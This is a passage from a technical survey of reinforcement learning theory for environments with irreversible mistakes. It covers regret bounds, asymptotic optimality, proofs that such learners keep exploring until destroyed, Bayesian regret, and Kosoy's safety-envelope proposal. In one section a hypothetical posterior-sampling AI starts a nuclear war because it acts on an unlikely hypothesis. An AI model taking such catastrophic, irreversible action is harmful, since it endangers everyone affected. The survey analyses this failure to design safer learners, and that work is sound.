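Recent work has brought the guarantees for recoverable environments close to the best possible. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presents the first practical algorithm to achieve regret of order √(span·S·A·T), apart from logarithms, without knowing the span. This matches the lower bound for long runs. But Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) report in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that the guarantee reaches this rate only once T exceeds span¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰. With two states, two actions and a span of 10, this is about 10²⁸ steps. Their own algorithm lowers this threshold to span²·S³·A, or 1,600 steps in the same case, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

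In the two-state example, with a span of 1,000 and a million steps, the rate in these results, √(span·S·A·T), is about 63,000, or 6% of the attainable reward, whereas the UCRL2 formula gave 2.8 million. A learner that knows the span needs about 16,000 steps before this rate applies, while one that doesn't know it needs about 16 million. Zamir and colleagues show that some such difference is unavoidable, because every algorithm that doesn't know the span must have additional regret that in some cases grows with the square of the span. It therefore helps to know in advance how much reward a mistake can lose, even when all mistakes are repairable.

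For a fixed communicating MDP, regret can grow much more slowly than √T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes a single algorithm that, without resets, has regret of K·log T plus smaller terms in every communicating MDP, where K is the best possible constant for that MDP. The result is asymptotic, so it gives little indication of how soon the logarithmic growth begins.

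Other papers extend the theory to more complicated problems while keeping the assumption. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) covers environments with a linear structure and notes that its assumption excludes "getting trapped in a bad state". *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves regret bounds for problems with constraints. It leaves the multichain case open because its proof needs a policy that settles into one connected region, and a multichain MDP may have no such policy.

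*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* covers irreversible environments. Its method uses the known transition graph to divide the MDP into regions within which the agent can always return to a state it has left. It learns the best behavior inside each region, then decides whether to stay or move to another. The paper proves that the basic algorithm finds an optimal policy after finite time, but it doesn't bound the reward lost along the way. The algorithm may also need data from several runs, since a single run may never visit all the relevant regions.

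### When errors cannot be repaired

Some errors, however, are irreparable. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues consider methods that try every possible behavior fundamentally unsuitable for surgical robots or autonomous weapons. The theorems above remain correct, but they don't cover an environment in which a wrong cut kills the patient. Algorithms like UCRL2 also give no warning when the environment falls outside the class for which their guarantees hold.

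One reply is to train the agent in a simulator or a controlled laboratory, where a programmer can restore the starting state after every failure. The strong results for repairable environments then apply during training, and the agent enters the real world already knowing what to avoid. This works well when the simulator reproduces the dangers accurately. For example, an agent can learn not to drive into walls by crashing in simulation, without putting anyone at risk.

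Plaut and colleagues accept that such training is possible. They argue, however, that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and that models often behave unpredictably there. Resets during training don't make errors in those situations repairable. In Kosoy's pair, a simulator is useful only if it shows correctly which action is fatal. If it is wrong one time in ten, an agent that relies on it does no better than one following the 90% reliable warning sign described earlier, and loses about a tenth of the attainable reward on average. More practice in the same simulator would make the agent more certain of what the simulator shows, but wouldn't correct the simulator's errors.

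## The view that a learner should be judged from where it stands

A self-driving car that has crashed can still do whatever is best for a crashed car, such as switching on its hazard lights. Some theorists require only this of a learner. They allow a very broad class of environments, including those with traps, and compare the learner with the best policy from its present history onward instead of the best policy from the start. A past mistake then affects the learner and the comparison policy equally, so it no longer counts against the learner.

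### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave this idea its standard form. Let h be the learner's history up to step t. V\*(h) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could still obtain from h onward, normalized to lie between 0 and 1. V(h) is the expected reward of the learner's own policy from h onward, discounted and normalized in the same way. The gap V\*(h) − V(h) measures how far the learner falls short of the best that is still possible.

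- A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap tends to zero.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to zero. It may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of its time.

If chance plays a role, the convergence must occur with probability 1. The discounting stays fixed as time goes to infinity, whereas the regret guarantees described earlier let γ tend to 1.

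The strong standard can be stricter than sublinear regret when mistakes are repairable. For example, a learner might face a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0 and 1, and pull the worse arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in a million steps. But just before each mistake the gap is at least 1 − γ, or 0.1 if γ is 0.9, so the gap does not converge to zero and the learner is weakly but not strongly optimal.

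### Which learners reach the standard

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal across all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, at least for discount functions that a program can compute. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop playing long runs of "down", because each run would reopen the gap between its value and the optimal value. A second environment could be identical up to that point, but give a reward of 1 per step after a long enough subsequent run of "down". The learner never makes such a run, so it never finds the reward, and its gap stays at 1/4 or more.

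*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids this result by using a policy that explores at random. The probability of exploring can tend to zero while the number of explorations still grows without limit. If the probability at step t is 1/t, the policy is expected to explore about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion. The gap is an expected value, so a small chance of exploring widens it only slightly.

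The learner Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration dies away. Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those with random outcomes, provided it does not become more and more farsighted.

No deterministic program meets even the weak standard in every computable environment, because an environment can run a copy of the program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program is about to take. The program then gets no reward, while the best policy gets 1 at every step.

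Some discount functions rule out weak optimality. Lattimore and Hutter's example gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so at any step t, half of the remaining weight lies at step 2t or later. To detect a hidden reward, an agent this farsighted may need to explore for as many steps as it has already taken, and it can't keep doing that and still be weakly optimal. Weakly optimal learners do exist under geometric discounting.

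*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* analyzes a version of Thompson sampling, the posterior sampling method described earlier. The learner follows each sampled environment's best policy long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted weight. The paper proves that the expected gap tends to zero in every environment of any countable class. The learner may never stop making bad decisions, but the probability that it makes one at a given step tends to zero over time.

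*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains this by sorting the environments the learner might draw into three groups. Some overestimate the available reward, and the learner loses confidence in them when it follows their policies and earns less than they predict. Others underestimate it, and the learner loses confidence in them when good policies earn more than they predict. The best policies for the remaining environments also work well in the true one.

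Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it can continue an exploratory plan after turning back would be better. It can also lose more reward than a learner that doesn't explore. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A learner that draws a new sample after each pull tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, losing about 500 units of reward. Staying with arm 1 for 1,000 rounds would lose 10.

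Leike and colleagues also show when a vanishing expected gap leads to sublinear regret. The environment must be recoverable, meaning that an agent can follow any policy for t steps, then switch to the best one, and lose a share of value that tends to zero as t grows. The planning horizon must also grow more slowly than t. With a fixed γ, recoverability is very demanding, because recovery has to become faster as time passes. So a guarantee about total reward still depends on assuming that mistakes can be repaired.

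AIXI does not meet even the weak standard in the class of all computable environments. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring.

### A learner in Hell passes

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the gap is large before the first action. If the learner makes the fatal choice, every policy earns 0 from then on, so V\* and V are both 0 and the gap is zero. The learner therefore passes the strong test. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms when some actions are irreversible.

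Traps can even make the standard easier to meet. Suppose every environment in a class has a button that permanently ends all reward. A policy that presses the button at the first step is strongly asymptotically optimal throughout the class without learning anything.

Two other regret measures exclude the effects of past errors in much the same way. Kosoy describes one for runs divided into episodes without resets. In each episode, it compares the learner with an agent that behaved exactly as the learner did in all earlier episodes but acts optimally in the current one. Plaut and colleagues discuss another, which compares the learner with a reference policy on the sequence of states the learner visited, ignoring that the reference policy might have reached better states.

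The table applies these standards to Kosoy's a-safe environment, where reward depends only on the state. The learner plays b on the first of a million steps.

| Standard | What the learner is compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | The best policy from the start | 999,999 |
| Episodic regret, 1,000-step episodes | The best policy from the start of each episode, given the learner's earlier behavior | 999 |
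| Regret on the states visited | The best policy on the learner's own states | 0 |
| Asymptotic optimality | The best policy from the current history | No gap after the first step |

Plaut and colleagues classify all such standards as a less obvious form of the assumption that errors are recoverable. The standards can be applied without assuming anything about the environment. But they leave the permanent loss out of the calculation, so anyone who takes a low score as evidence that the learner did well overall is assuming that errors are recoverable.

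### When the environment reacts to the learner

The same issue arises in research on experts algorithms. An "expert" is any strategy that recommends an action in each round, and the algorithm decides which expert to follow. The usual guarantee is that the algorithm's average reward approaches what the best single expert would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo object that the opponent might have moved differently if the algorithm had followed a different expert.

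The main example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, constant defection earns 5 + 999, or 1,004 points, while constant cooperation would earn 3,000. But when the learner always defects, the opponent's recorded moves are one cooperation followed by 999 defections. Against that fixed sequence, constant cooperation scores only 3 points, so the defecting learner has no regret.

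De Farias and Megiddo's alternative follows each chosen expert for longer and longer stretches and scores it only by the rewards it earns in them. The opponent then has time to respond, and the algorithm can learn to cooperate. Whatever the opponent does, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as the average any expert earned in the rounds when the algorithm followed it. This still judges the learner from where it stands, because an expert followed only after a disaster gets a low score even if it did not cause the disaster.

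The algorithm needs an extra condition to match what the best expert would have earned if followed from the start. De Farias and Megiddo show why with a version of Matching Pennies, in which the learner wins a round if its choice of heads or tails differs from the opponent's. The opponent has a secret string of, say, 20 choices. If the learner's first 20 choices match it, the opponent plays tails forever, and the learner can win every later round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent chooses at random forever, and the learner's average winnings are zero. The learner gets only one attempt at guessing the string, with about a one in a million chance of success.

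The condition, called flexibility, is that the average reward from following an expert approaches the same value whatever happened before. An opponent that never cooperates again after a single defection is not flexible. So when the comparison includes what could have happened, the theorem again requires that mistakes can be repaired.

*Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) calls an environment reactive if it responds to the agent's actions. Traps can exist only in reactive environments, so regret on a fixed sequence leaves out the loss that traps cause.

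### Why such learners eventually destroy themselves

Asymptotic optimality does not penalize a learner for past mistakes, but it does penalize failing to discover a reward that may still be available. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this requirement forces the learner to keep taking risks. Their theorem covers learners that are strongly optimal in every computable environment. It assumes the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning the learner's prospects never approach the maximum reward forever.

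Under this assumption, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring and, in that situation, a fixed plan of finite length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The learner is therefore either destroyed or eventually has no such recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

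The proof first shows that the learner must try every computable plan infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

1. Suppose the learner tries some plan only five times, although it keeps getting the chance to try it again.
2. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth try, and then gives a reward of 1 forever.
3. The learner never makes the sixth try, so it has the same experience in both environments.
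4. In the second environment, the best policy is always about to secure the maximum reward, while the learner's prospects stay below it. The gap does not vanish, so the learner isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

This argument works directly for one-step plans, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans by induction. If each try of a plan has at least probability ε of destroying the learner, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. The probability of surviving infinitely many tries is zero.

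An asymptotically optimal learner has to keep trying the plan despite evidence that it is dangerous, because no finite amount of evidence rules out an environment in which the next try succeeds. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. An asymptotically optimal learner would have to keep jumping. The child thought flying was unlikely and never tried it, but was bothered by what might be lost by not knowing.

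A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal learners, which are either destroyed or reach a point where opportunities for destruction no longer make up a fixed share of their time. Cohen and colleagues also show that the three learners they consider most interesting (Thompson sampling, Inq and the earlier BayesExp) try everything even if a heaven is accessible.

The theorem gives no estimate of how soon destruction comes. A learner that tried a plan with probability 1/t at step t would need about 10⁴³ steps to try it 100 times. Incapacitation also isn't always bad. Cohen and colleagues note that a chess program loses nothing by lacking the ability to destroy itself, but they argue that a person or an autopilot could lose that ability only by losing a great deal of other capacity.

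The result also depends on how broad the class of environments is. The learner has to take seriously even environments whose laws change without warning after a particular number of tries. A narrower class could exclude them, but someone would then have to decide in advance which possibilities the learner may ignore.

AIXI avoids this because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent whose discount factor is 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that it will never give a reward. Trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, versus 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward is at least 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent therefore never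 tries again, and misses the reward if action 1 later starts giving it. Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable, given what they prove about the alternative.

### Whether a better standard is available

The best argument for asymptotic optimality is that the alternatives fare badly when the class contains every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) compare several of them in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, because for any two policies there is an environment that, once they diverge, rewards the first forever and punishes the second forever. Average performance depends on the choice of prior. Strong asymptotic optimality was thought to be impossible at the time, so Leike and Hutter called weak asymptotic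 optimality the only possible standard on their list that was not trivial. A later agent, Inq, meets the strong standard with a randomized policy.

Leike and Hutter nevertheless doubted that weak optimality is a good criterion. They noted that a learner can achieve it by entering traps, and that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They left open what a good criterion would be.

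*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats AIXI's failure to become asymptotically optimal under some priors as a problem, and suggests that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is a reason to be cautious about this remedy where destruction is possible, because the added exploration also makes the learner try dangerous plans.

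Kosoy makes a different objection, that optimality in the limit of time gives up most of the utility even without traps. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the first 1,000 together carry only 0.004% of the total weight, measured from the start. A learner could earn nothing for 1,000 steps, act perfectly from then on, and be asymptotically optimal despite losing more than 99.99% of the attainable value. Lattimore and Hutter also acknowledged that people usually care about more immediate behavior. Kosoy's own regret bound therefore counts every loss from the first step, in the limit as γ approaches 1. This includes the full loss from a fatal first choice, so the two-environment proof again shows that no learner can succeed in every environment.

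## The view that success should be averaged over a prior

No learner can succeed in every environment of a rich class, but we can look for the one that performs best on average, with environments weighted by a prior. Some policy has the highest average whether or not the environments contain traps, so a learner can always meet this standard in principle, which is not true of sublinear regret. Kosoy regards coming close to the highest average as the only obvious requirement for a learner whose prior contains traps.

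### Bayes-optimality and Bayesian regret

Suppose the prior gives environment k the probability wₖ. Let Vₖ(π) be the expected normalized reward of policy π in that environment, and Vₖ\* the most that any policy can earn there. Then

> Average value of π = Σₖ wₖ Vₖ(π)
>
> Bayesian regret of π = Σₖ wₖ (Vₖ\* − Vₖ(π))

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value. It also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the terms Vₖ\* don't depend on π. That regret can still be large, because it is measured against an agent that knows the true environment, while Bayes-optimality only compares policies that start from the same beliefs. The regret of the Bayes-optimal policy equals the average value that knowing the true environment would have added.

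In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent chooses between two buttons, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0. If the prior gives each button an equal chance of being the good one, every policy has an expected long-run average reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that knows which button is good earns 1. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, but still has a Bayesian regret of 1/2 per step.

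*An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) uses an equivalent pair to compare average and worst-case success. Tossing a fair coin improves the worst case, as shown earlier, but leaves the average at 1/2. In general, a learner that aims only to maximize the average never needs to randomize.

If the first button is the good one with probability 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy presses it and has a Bayesian regret of 0.1. The least favorable prior gives the two buttons even odds. The Bayes-optimal probability of success is then 1/2, which is also the highest probability a learner can guarantee whichever button is good. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that for finite sets of environments, and for goals such as reaching a target state, the highest probability of success that a learner can guarantee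 in every environment equals the lowest Bayes-optimal probability of success over all priors.

A Bayes-optimal learner also avoids the bad bet that optimistic algorithms make on an untried action with a 1% chance of being good. It sticks to the known action, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step, so its Bayesian regret per step is 1% of 1/2, or 0.005. This regret doesn't shrink in longer runs, but it is small.

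### What an average guarantees in each environment

A bound on Bayesian regret implies a bound for each environment separately. The argument given earlier for equal prior weights works for any prior, since no single term of the sum can exceed the whole. If Regₖ is the policy's regret in environment k and B is its Bayesian regret, then wₖ · Regₖ ≤ B, and therefore

> Regₖ ≤ B / wₖ

With N equally likely hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by N, which is how Kosoy turns a Bayesian bound into a worst-case one. Bordais and Raskin use the same argument for probabilities of success. An average success rate of 99.95% guarantees at least 95% success in an environment whose prior probability is 1%.

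The bound can be uninformative for an unlikely environment. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the first button is the good one. The Bayes-optimal policy presses it, and its Bayesian regret is 0.01. In the likely environment, the bound limits regret to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the actual regret is 0. In the unlikely environment, the bound is 0.01/0.01, or 1, which guarantees nothing because normalized regret can never exceed 1. The policy's actual regret there is also 1.

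Priors over infinitely many environments have the same difficulty, because most of the probabilities must be tiny. A prior that favors simple environments might assign probability 2⁻²⁰ to an environment with a 20-bit description. The bound would then limit regret in that environment only if Bayesian regret were below about one in a million.

A guarantee for most of the prior is easier to get. If Bayesian regret is 0.01, the environments in which the policy's normalized regret is 1/2 or more have a combined probability of at most 2%, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.01. This bound holds for any number of environments, but it doesn't identify the ones in which the policy fails.

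A prior is learnable if some family of policies has Bayesian regret that tends to zero as γ tends to 1. When the prior gives positive probability to every member of a finite or countable class, it is learnable exactly when the class is. The regret in environment k is at most B/wₖ, where B is the Bayesian regret and wₖ is the prior probability of k, so if B tends to zero, the regret in each environment does too. Conversely, if regret tends to zero in each environment, so does its average over the prior, because regret never exceeds 1.

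Changing the odds therefore changes the size of the unavoidable loss, but it cannot make the two-button problem learnable unless one of the probabilities becomes zero. Bayesian regret remains at 0.01 when the odds are 99 to 1, and at about one in a million when they are a million to one.

A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for the deep case. If so, these algorithms work to the extent that the world resembles a learnable prior, in which traps are absent or avoidable.

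### How traps depend on the division into hypotheses

A prior over environments also defines a single mixed environment, in which chance first selects one of the hypotheses and then runs it. The mixture gives the probability of everything the learner might observe, so it alone determines which policy is Bayes-optimal. Bayesian regret also depends on how we divide the mixture into hypotheses. Writing V\* for the value of the best policy in an environment, the lowest possible Bayesian regret is

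> Σₖ wₖ V\*(hypothesis k) − V\*(mixture)

The first term is what an informed agent would earn, which depends on which facts we count as its information. With two hypotheses for the two buttons, the informed agent earns 1, and the regret is 1/2. If we merge the hypotheses into one environment with a hidden coin toss, as described earlier, the informed agent earns only 1/2, and the regret is zero.

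Kosoy concludes that what counts as a trap depends on how we divide uncertainty between the agent's ignorance and chance in the world. If we attribute all of it to chance, regret is zero under every prior, but the learner has nothing to learn.

There are also divisions between these extremes. Suppose an agent must first choose between two doors, one of them fatal, without any information about which. Behind the safe door are two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. All four combinations are equally likely. The Bayes-optimal agent survives half the time and then needs at most one wrong pull to find the better lever, so its expected average reward over a long run is about 1/2. The table shows its Bayesian regret in the limit under four divisions.

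| Hypotheses | What the informed agent knows | What the informed agent earns | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, one for each combination | Door and lever | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two, one for each door | Door | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two, one for each lever | Lever | 1/2 | 0 |
| One | Neither | 1/2 | 0 |

The division by lever treats the door as a matter of chance and the lever as something to learn. It is the only one of the four divisions that gives the agent something it can learn.

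Kosoy proposes to study all the divisions of a mixture for which Bayesian regret tends to zero, since each represents information that the agent can learn. One could then ask how much data the agent needs, either for a particular division or for all of them. In the lever example, it needs a single pull. Kosoy considers the amount of data needed, known as sample complexity, essential to any theory of learning, and wants a definition that still works when the prior has traps and the agent has unlimited computing power.

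Kosoy expects that a mixture can typically be divided in many ways for which its long-run value equals the average value of its parts. Suppose the first button is good with probability 0.7, so that pressing it earns 0.7 on average.

- We could divide this belief into two equally likely hypotheses under which the probability is 0.5 and 0.9. The best policies for them earn 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7, so there is no regret. Pressing the first button is a best choice under both hypotheses.
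- We could instead use probabilities of 0.4 and 1. The best policies now earn 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8, so the regret is 0.1. Under the 0.4 hypothesis, an informed agent would press the other button.

The proposal makes learning meaningful when the original prior is unlearnable, but it doesn't make the agent any safer. An agent with vanishing regret under the division by lever still dies at the door half the time. Anyone who states such a regret bound therefore has to say which dangers the division treats as chance.

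### When a safe inspection reveals the danger

Some priors with traps are learnable without any change to the hypotheses. Raskin describes two environments in which the agent must eventually choose between two irreversible actions, and the correct choice differs between them. Before choosing, the agent takes a harmless action that leads to a different state in each environment. The agent then knows which environment it is in and can always choose correctly. If it loses one step of reward by taking the harmless action, its total regret is at most 1, however long the run.

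More often, an inspection gives only statistical evidence. Bordais and Raskin give the example of a card game in which a deck contains two copies of one card and one of another, and the player must guess which card has two copies. The guess is final, but the player may first draw cards one at a time, each from the full deck. A player who must guess after one draw should name the card drawn, and is right with probability 2/3.

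Each draw doubles the odds that the card drawn is the duplicated one, because a card is twice as likely to appear if it is duplicated. Suppose the player starts with a probability of 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1, that card 2 is duplicated. Drawing card 2 raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7. Drawing card 1 lowers them to 3 to 2, a probability of 3/5.

A player who starts at even odds and draws until one card is 20 ahead ends with odds of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. This takes about 60 draws, because the duplicated card's lead grows by an average of a third per draw. If each draw gives up one step of reward and a wrong guess ends all reward, the expected regret over a million steps is about 61, of which 60 comes from drawing and 1 from the risk of a wrong guess. For a run of T steps, the player can wait for a lead of log₂ T, which leaves a chance of about 1/T of losing about T steps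 of reward. Regret is then about 3 log₂ T + 1, so average regret tends to zero even though the player is never certain.

An agent can also learn from an event that fails to happen. In another of Raskin's examples, repeating one action eventually leads to a good permanent state in one environment but never in the other. If each attempt has a 1/2 chance of success in the first environment, 20 attempts without success give odds of about a million to one in favor of the second. The agent can then switch to the action that succeeds there.

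In each of these examples, the inspection is harmless under every hypothesis and gives different observations under different hypotheses. The two-button panel offers no such inspection. Kosoy notes that people often investigate a danger safely before they face it, and suggests looking for priors that allow this.

According to Kosoy, checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. Bordais and Raskin consider a similar question, whether the average probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1. This question is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But if the number of environments is fixed, an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time.

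### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has proposed a type of learnable prior, called the "expanding safety envelope", that would be easier to recognize. Each hypothesis in the prior comes with a list of state-action pairs labeled as safe. If the hypothesis is true, none of these pairs may be a trap. For every state, the list must also include an action that is optimal for an agent planning far enough ahead.

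1. It finds the actions that are on the safe list of every hypothesis it still considers possible. If its current state has no such action, the method fails.
2. It chooses among these actions at random until it settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting.
3. It learns where the permitted actions lead within this set, and discards the hypotheses that predicted something else.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be on every remaining list. The agent adds them to its permitted actions and repeats the process.

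It stops when it has enough permitted actions to act optimally or when a round adds nothing new.

For example, suppose an agent operates a pump that might be fragile, standard or reinforced. The agent earns 1/3, 2/3 or 1 per step for running it at low, medium or high speed. A speed that is too high permanently breaks the pump. An alarm sometimes sounds while the pump is running.

| Type of pump | Speeds labeled safe | Alarm rate at low speed | Alarm rate at medium speed |
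|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Low | 30% | Pump breaks |
| Standard | Low, medium | 10% | 30% |
| Reinforced | Low, medium, high | 10% | 10% |

Only low speed is on all three lists, so the agent starts there. If the alarm rate settles near 10%, the agent rules out the fragile pump, and medium speed is then on both remaining lists. If the rate is still near 10% at medium speed, the pump must be the reinforced type, and the agent can use high speed. The agent reaches the best speed for each type of pump and risks a breakdown only in the unlikely case that unusual data cause it to misidentify the pump.

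If the alarm rate at low speed were 10% for all three pumps, the agent would never leave low speed, even if only one pump in a hundred were fragile, because the envelope depends only on which hypotheses are possible. A Bayes-optimal agent also takes into account how likely they are. It would take the risk, because medium speed would earn 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66 on average, compared with 0.33 for low speed.

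Kosoy argues that a computer could check in polynomial time whether this procedure succeeds for a given prior. Under each hypothesis, the sets of states in which the agent can settle don't overlap, so there are no more sets than states. This limits the number of cases the check has to follow in each round.

The envelope is still a proposal. Kosoy left open what regret bounds hold for priors of this type, and how to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the procedure works when it fails for the prior as a whole. Finding that set exactly may be infeasible, but Kosoy speculates that a good approximation may be possible, and that its limits may be connected to the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate solutions to certain problems. The method also relies on whoever writes the safe lists, because if every list wrongly includes a fatal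 action, the agent may take it in the first round.

Kosoy sees the envelope as an example of a more general principle, which is to be optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss. Kosoy suggests that this principle, though not the same as Bayes-optimality, may approximate it well enough. It might also improve guarantees for repairable mistakes. In bounds based on the diameter or the bias span, the worst possible mistake weakens the guarantee for the whole run. An agent might have a much better bound if it treated a mistake that takes 10,000 steps to repair almost like a trap, and investigated before risking it.

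### Why posterior sampling fails

Posterior sampling also uses a prior, but it can behave very differently from a Bayes-optimal policy. In each episode it draws a new hypothesis from its current posterior and acts on it, so it occasionally acts on an unlikely one. Even occasionally is too often if the action is fatal when the hypothesis is wrong.

A critic raised this problem with Kosoy using the example of nuclear war. Suppose an AI system that uses posterior sampling gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that starting a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the war would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. The system would start one with probability 5% in each episode. Without new evidence, the probability that it does so at least once is 64% in 20 episodes (1 − 0.95²⁰) and more than 99% in 100.

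A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would compare the benefit of war, weighted by 5%, with the harm, weighted by 95%. It would start a war only if the possible benefit was at least 19 times the possible harm. Posterior sampling ignores the harm because it optimizes only for the environment it has drawn.

Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or greatly reduce its probability. The agent's initial policy would favor peace, and this policy would lose value much faster if the hypothesis were true. On one reading, the absence of such losses would be evidence against the hypothesis before the agent acted on it.

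This can have a large effect. Suppose the pro-war hypothesis predicts a visible loss in half of all peaceful episodes, while the alternative predicts none. Each peaceful episode without a loss halves the odds of the pro-war hypothesis, so its probability falls from 5% to 2.6%, then 1.3%, and so on. The chance that the agent starts a war within 20 episodes is then about 10% instead of 64%. But half of this risk comes from the first episode, before the agent has any evidence. If the two hypotheses make the same predictions during peace, the risk stays at 64%.

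Kosoy's reply was tentative, and Kosoy agrees that posterior sampling is more or less guaranteed to enter any trap if it runs long enough. Kosoy's algorithm therefore modifies posterior sampling. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η, and it takes an action directly only if the action is safe under every remaining hypothesis. If the best action under the sampled hypothesis fails this test, an advisor decides what to do.

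An agent that drops unlikely hypotheses risks dropping the true one. If N hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the true one's probability ever falls below the threshold η is at most ηN. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1%, this bound is 1%. A hypothesis with a probability of 5% would not be dropped at this threshold, so the agent relies on the safety test to prevent a war.

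### How hard it is to compute the Bayes-optimal policy

When there are no traps, posterior sampling over an explicit list of MDPs runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and over long horizons it performs nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy. Kosoy asked whether any efficient algorithm could do the same when traps are present. If P ≠ NP, none can, even if the environments are deterministic. In some cases, every efficient algorithm falls short of the Bayes-optimal value by at least an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses.

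A construction based on the logic problem 3-SAT shows how such difficulty arises. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. We can turn a formula with N clauses into a prior as follows.

- The agent walks along a corridor with one junction for each variable. It turns left to make the variable true and right to make it false.
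- There is one environment for each clause, and all are equally likely. If a turn satisfies the clause, the agent goes to a state with reward 1 forever. Otherwise it goes on to the next junction.
- An agent that passes the last junction without satisfying the clause gets a reward of 0 forever.

Each environment is easy on its own, since the agent only has to make one of three correct turns. But the agent doesn't know which clause applies, and the corridor looks the same in every environment until the reward appears. A deterministic policy therefore assigns true or false to every variable, and its average long-run value is the share of clauses the assignment satisfies. If the formula can be satisfied, the Bayes-optimal value is 1. If not, it is at most 1 − 1/N. An efficient algorithm that always came closer than 1/N to the Bayes-optimal value could therefore solve 3-SAT, so no such algorithm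 exists unless P = NP.

This gap is 10% with ten clauses but only 0.1% with a thousand. A stronger theorem by Johan Håstad gives a gap that does not shrink as the number of clauses grows. It shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be satisfied from those in which no choice satisfies appreciably more than 7/8 of the clauses. In the corridor, an agent that turns at random succeeds with probability 7/8 if each clause has three different variables. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always do appreciably better, even when another policy would succeed every time.

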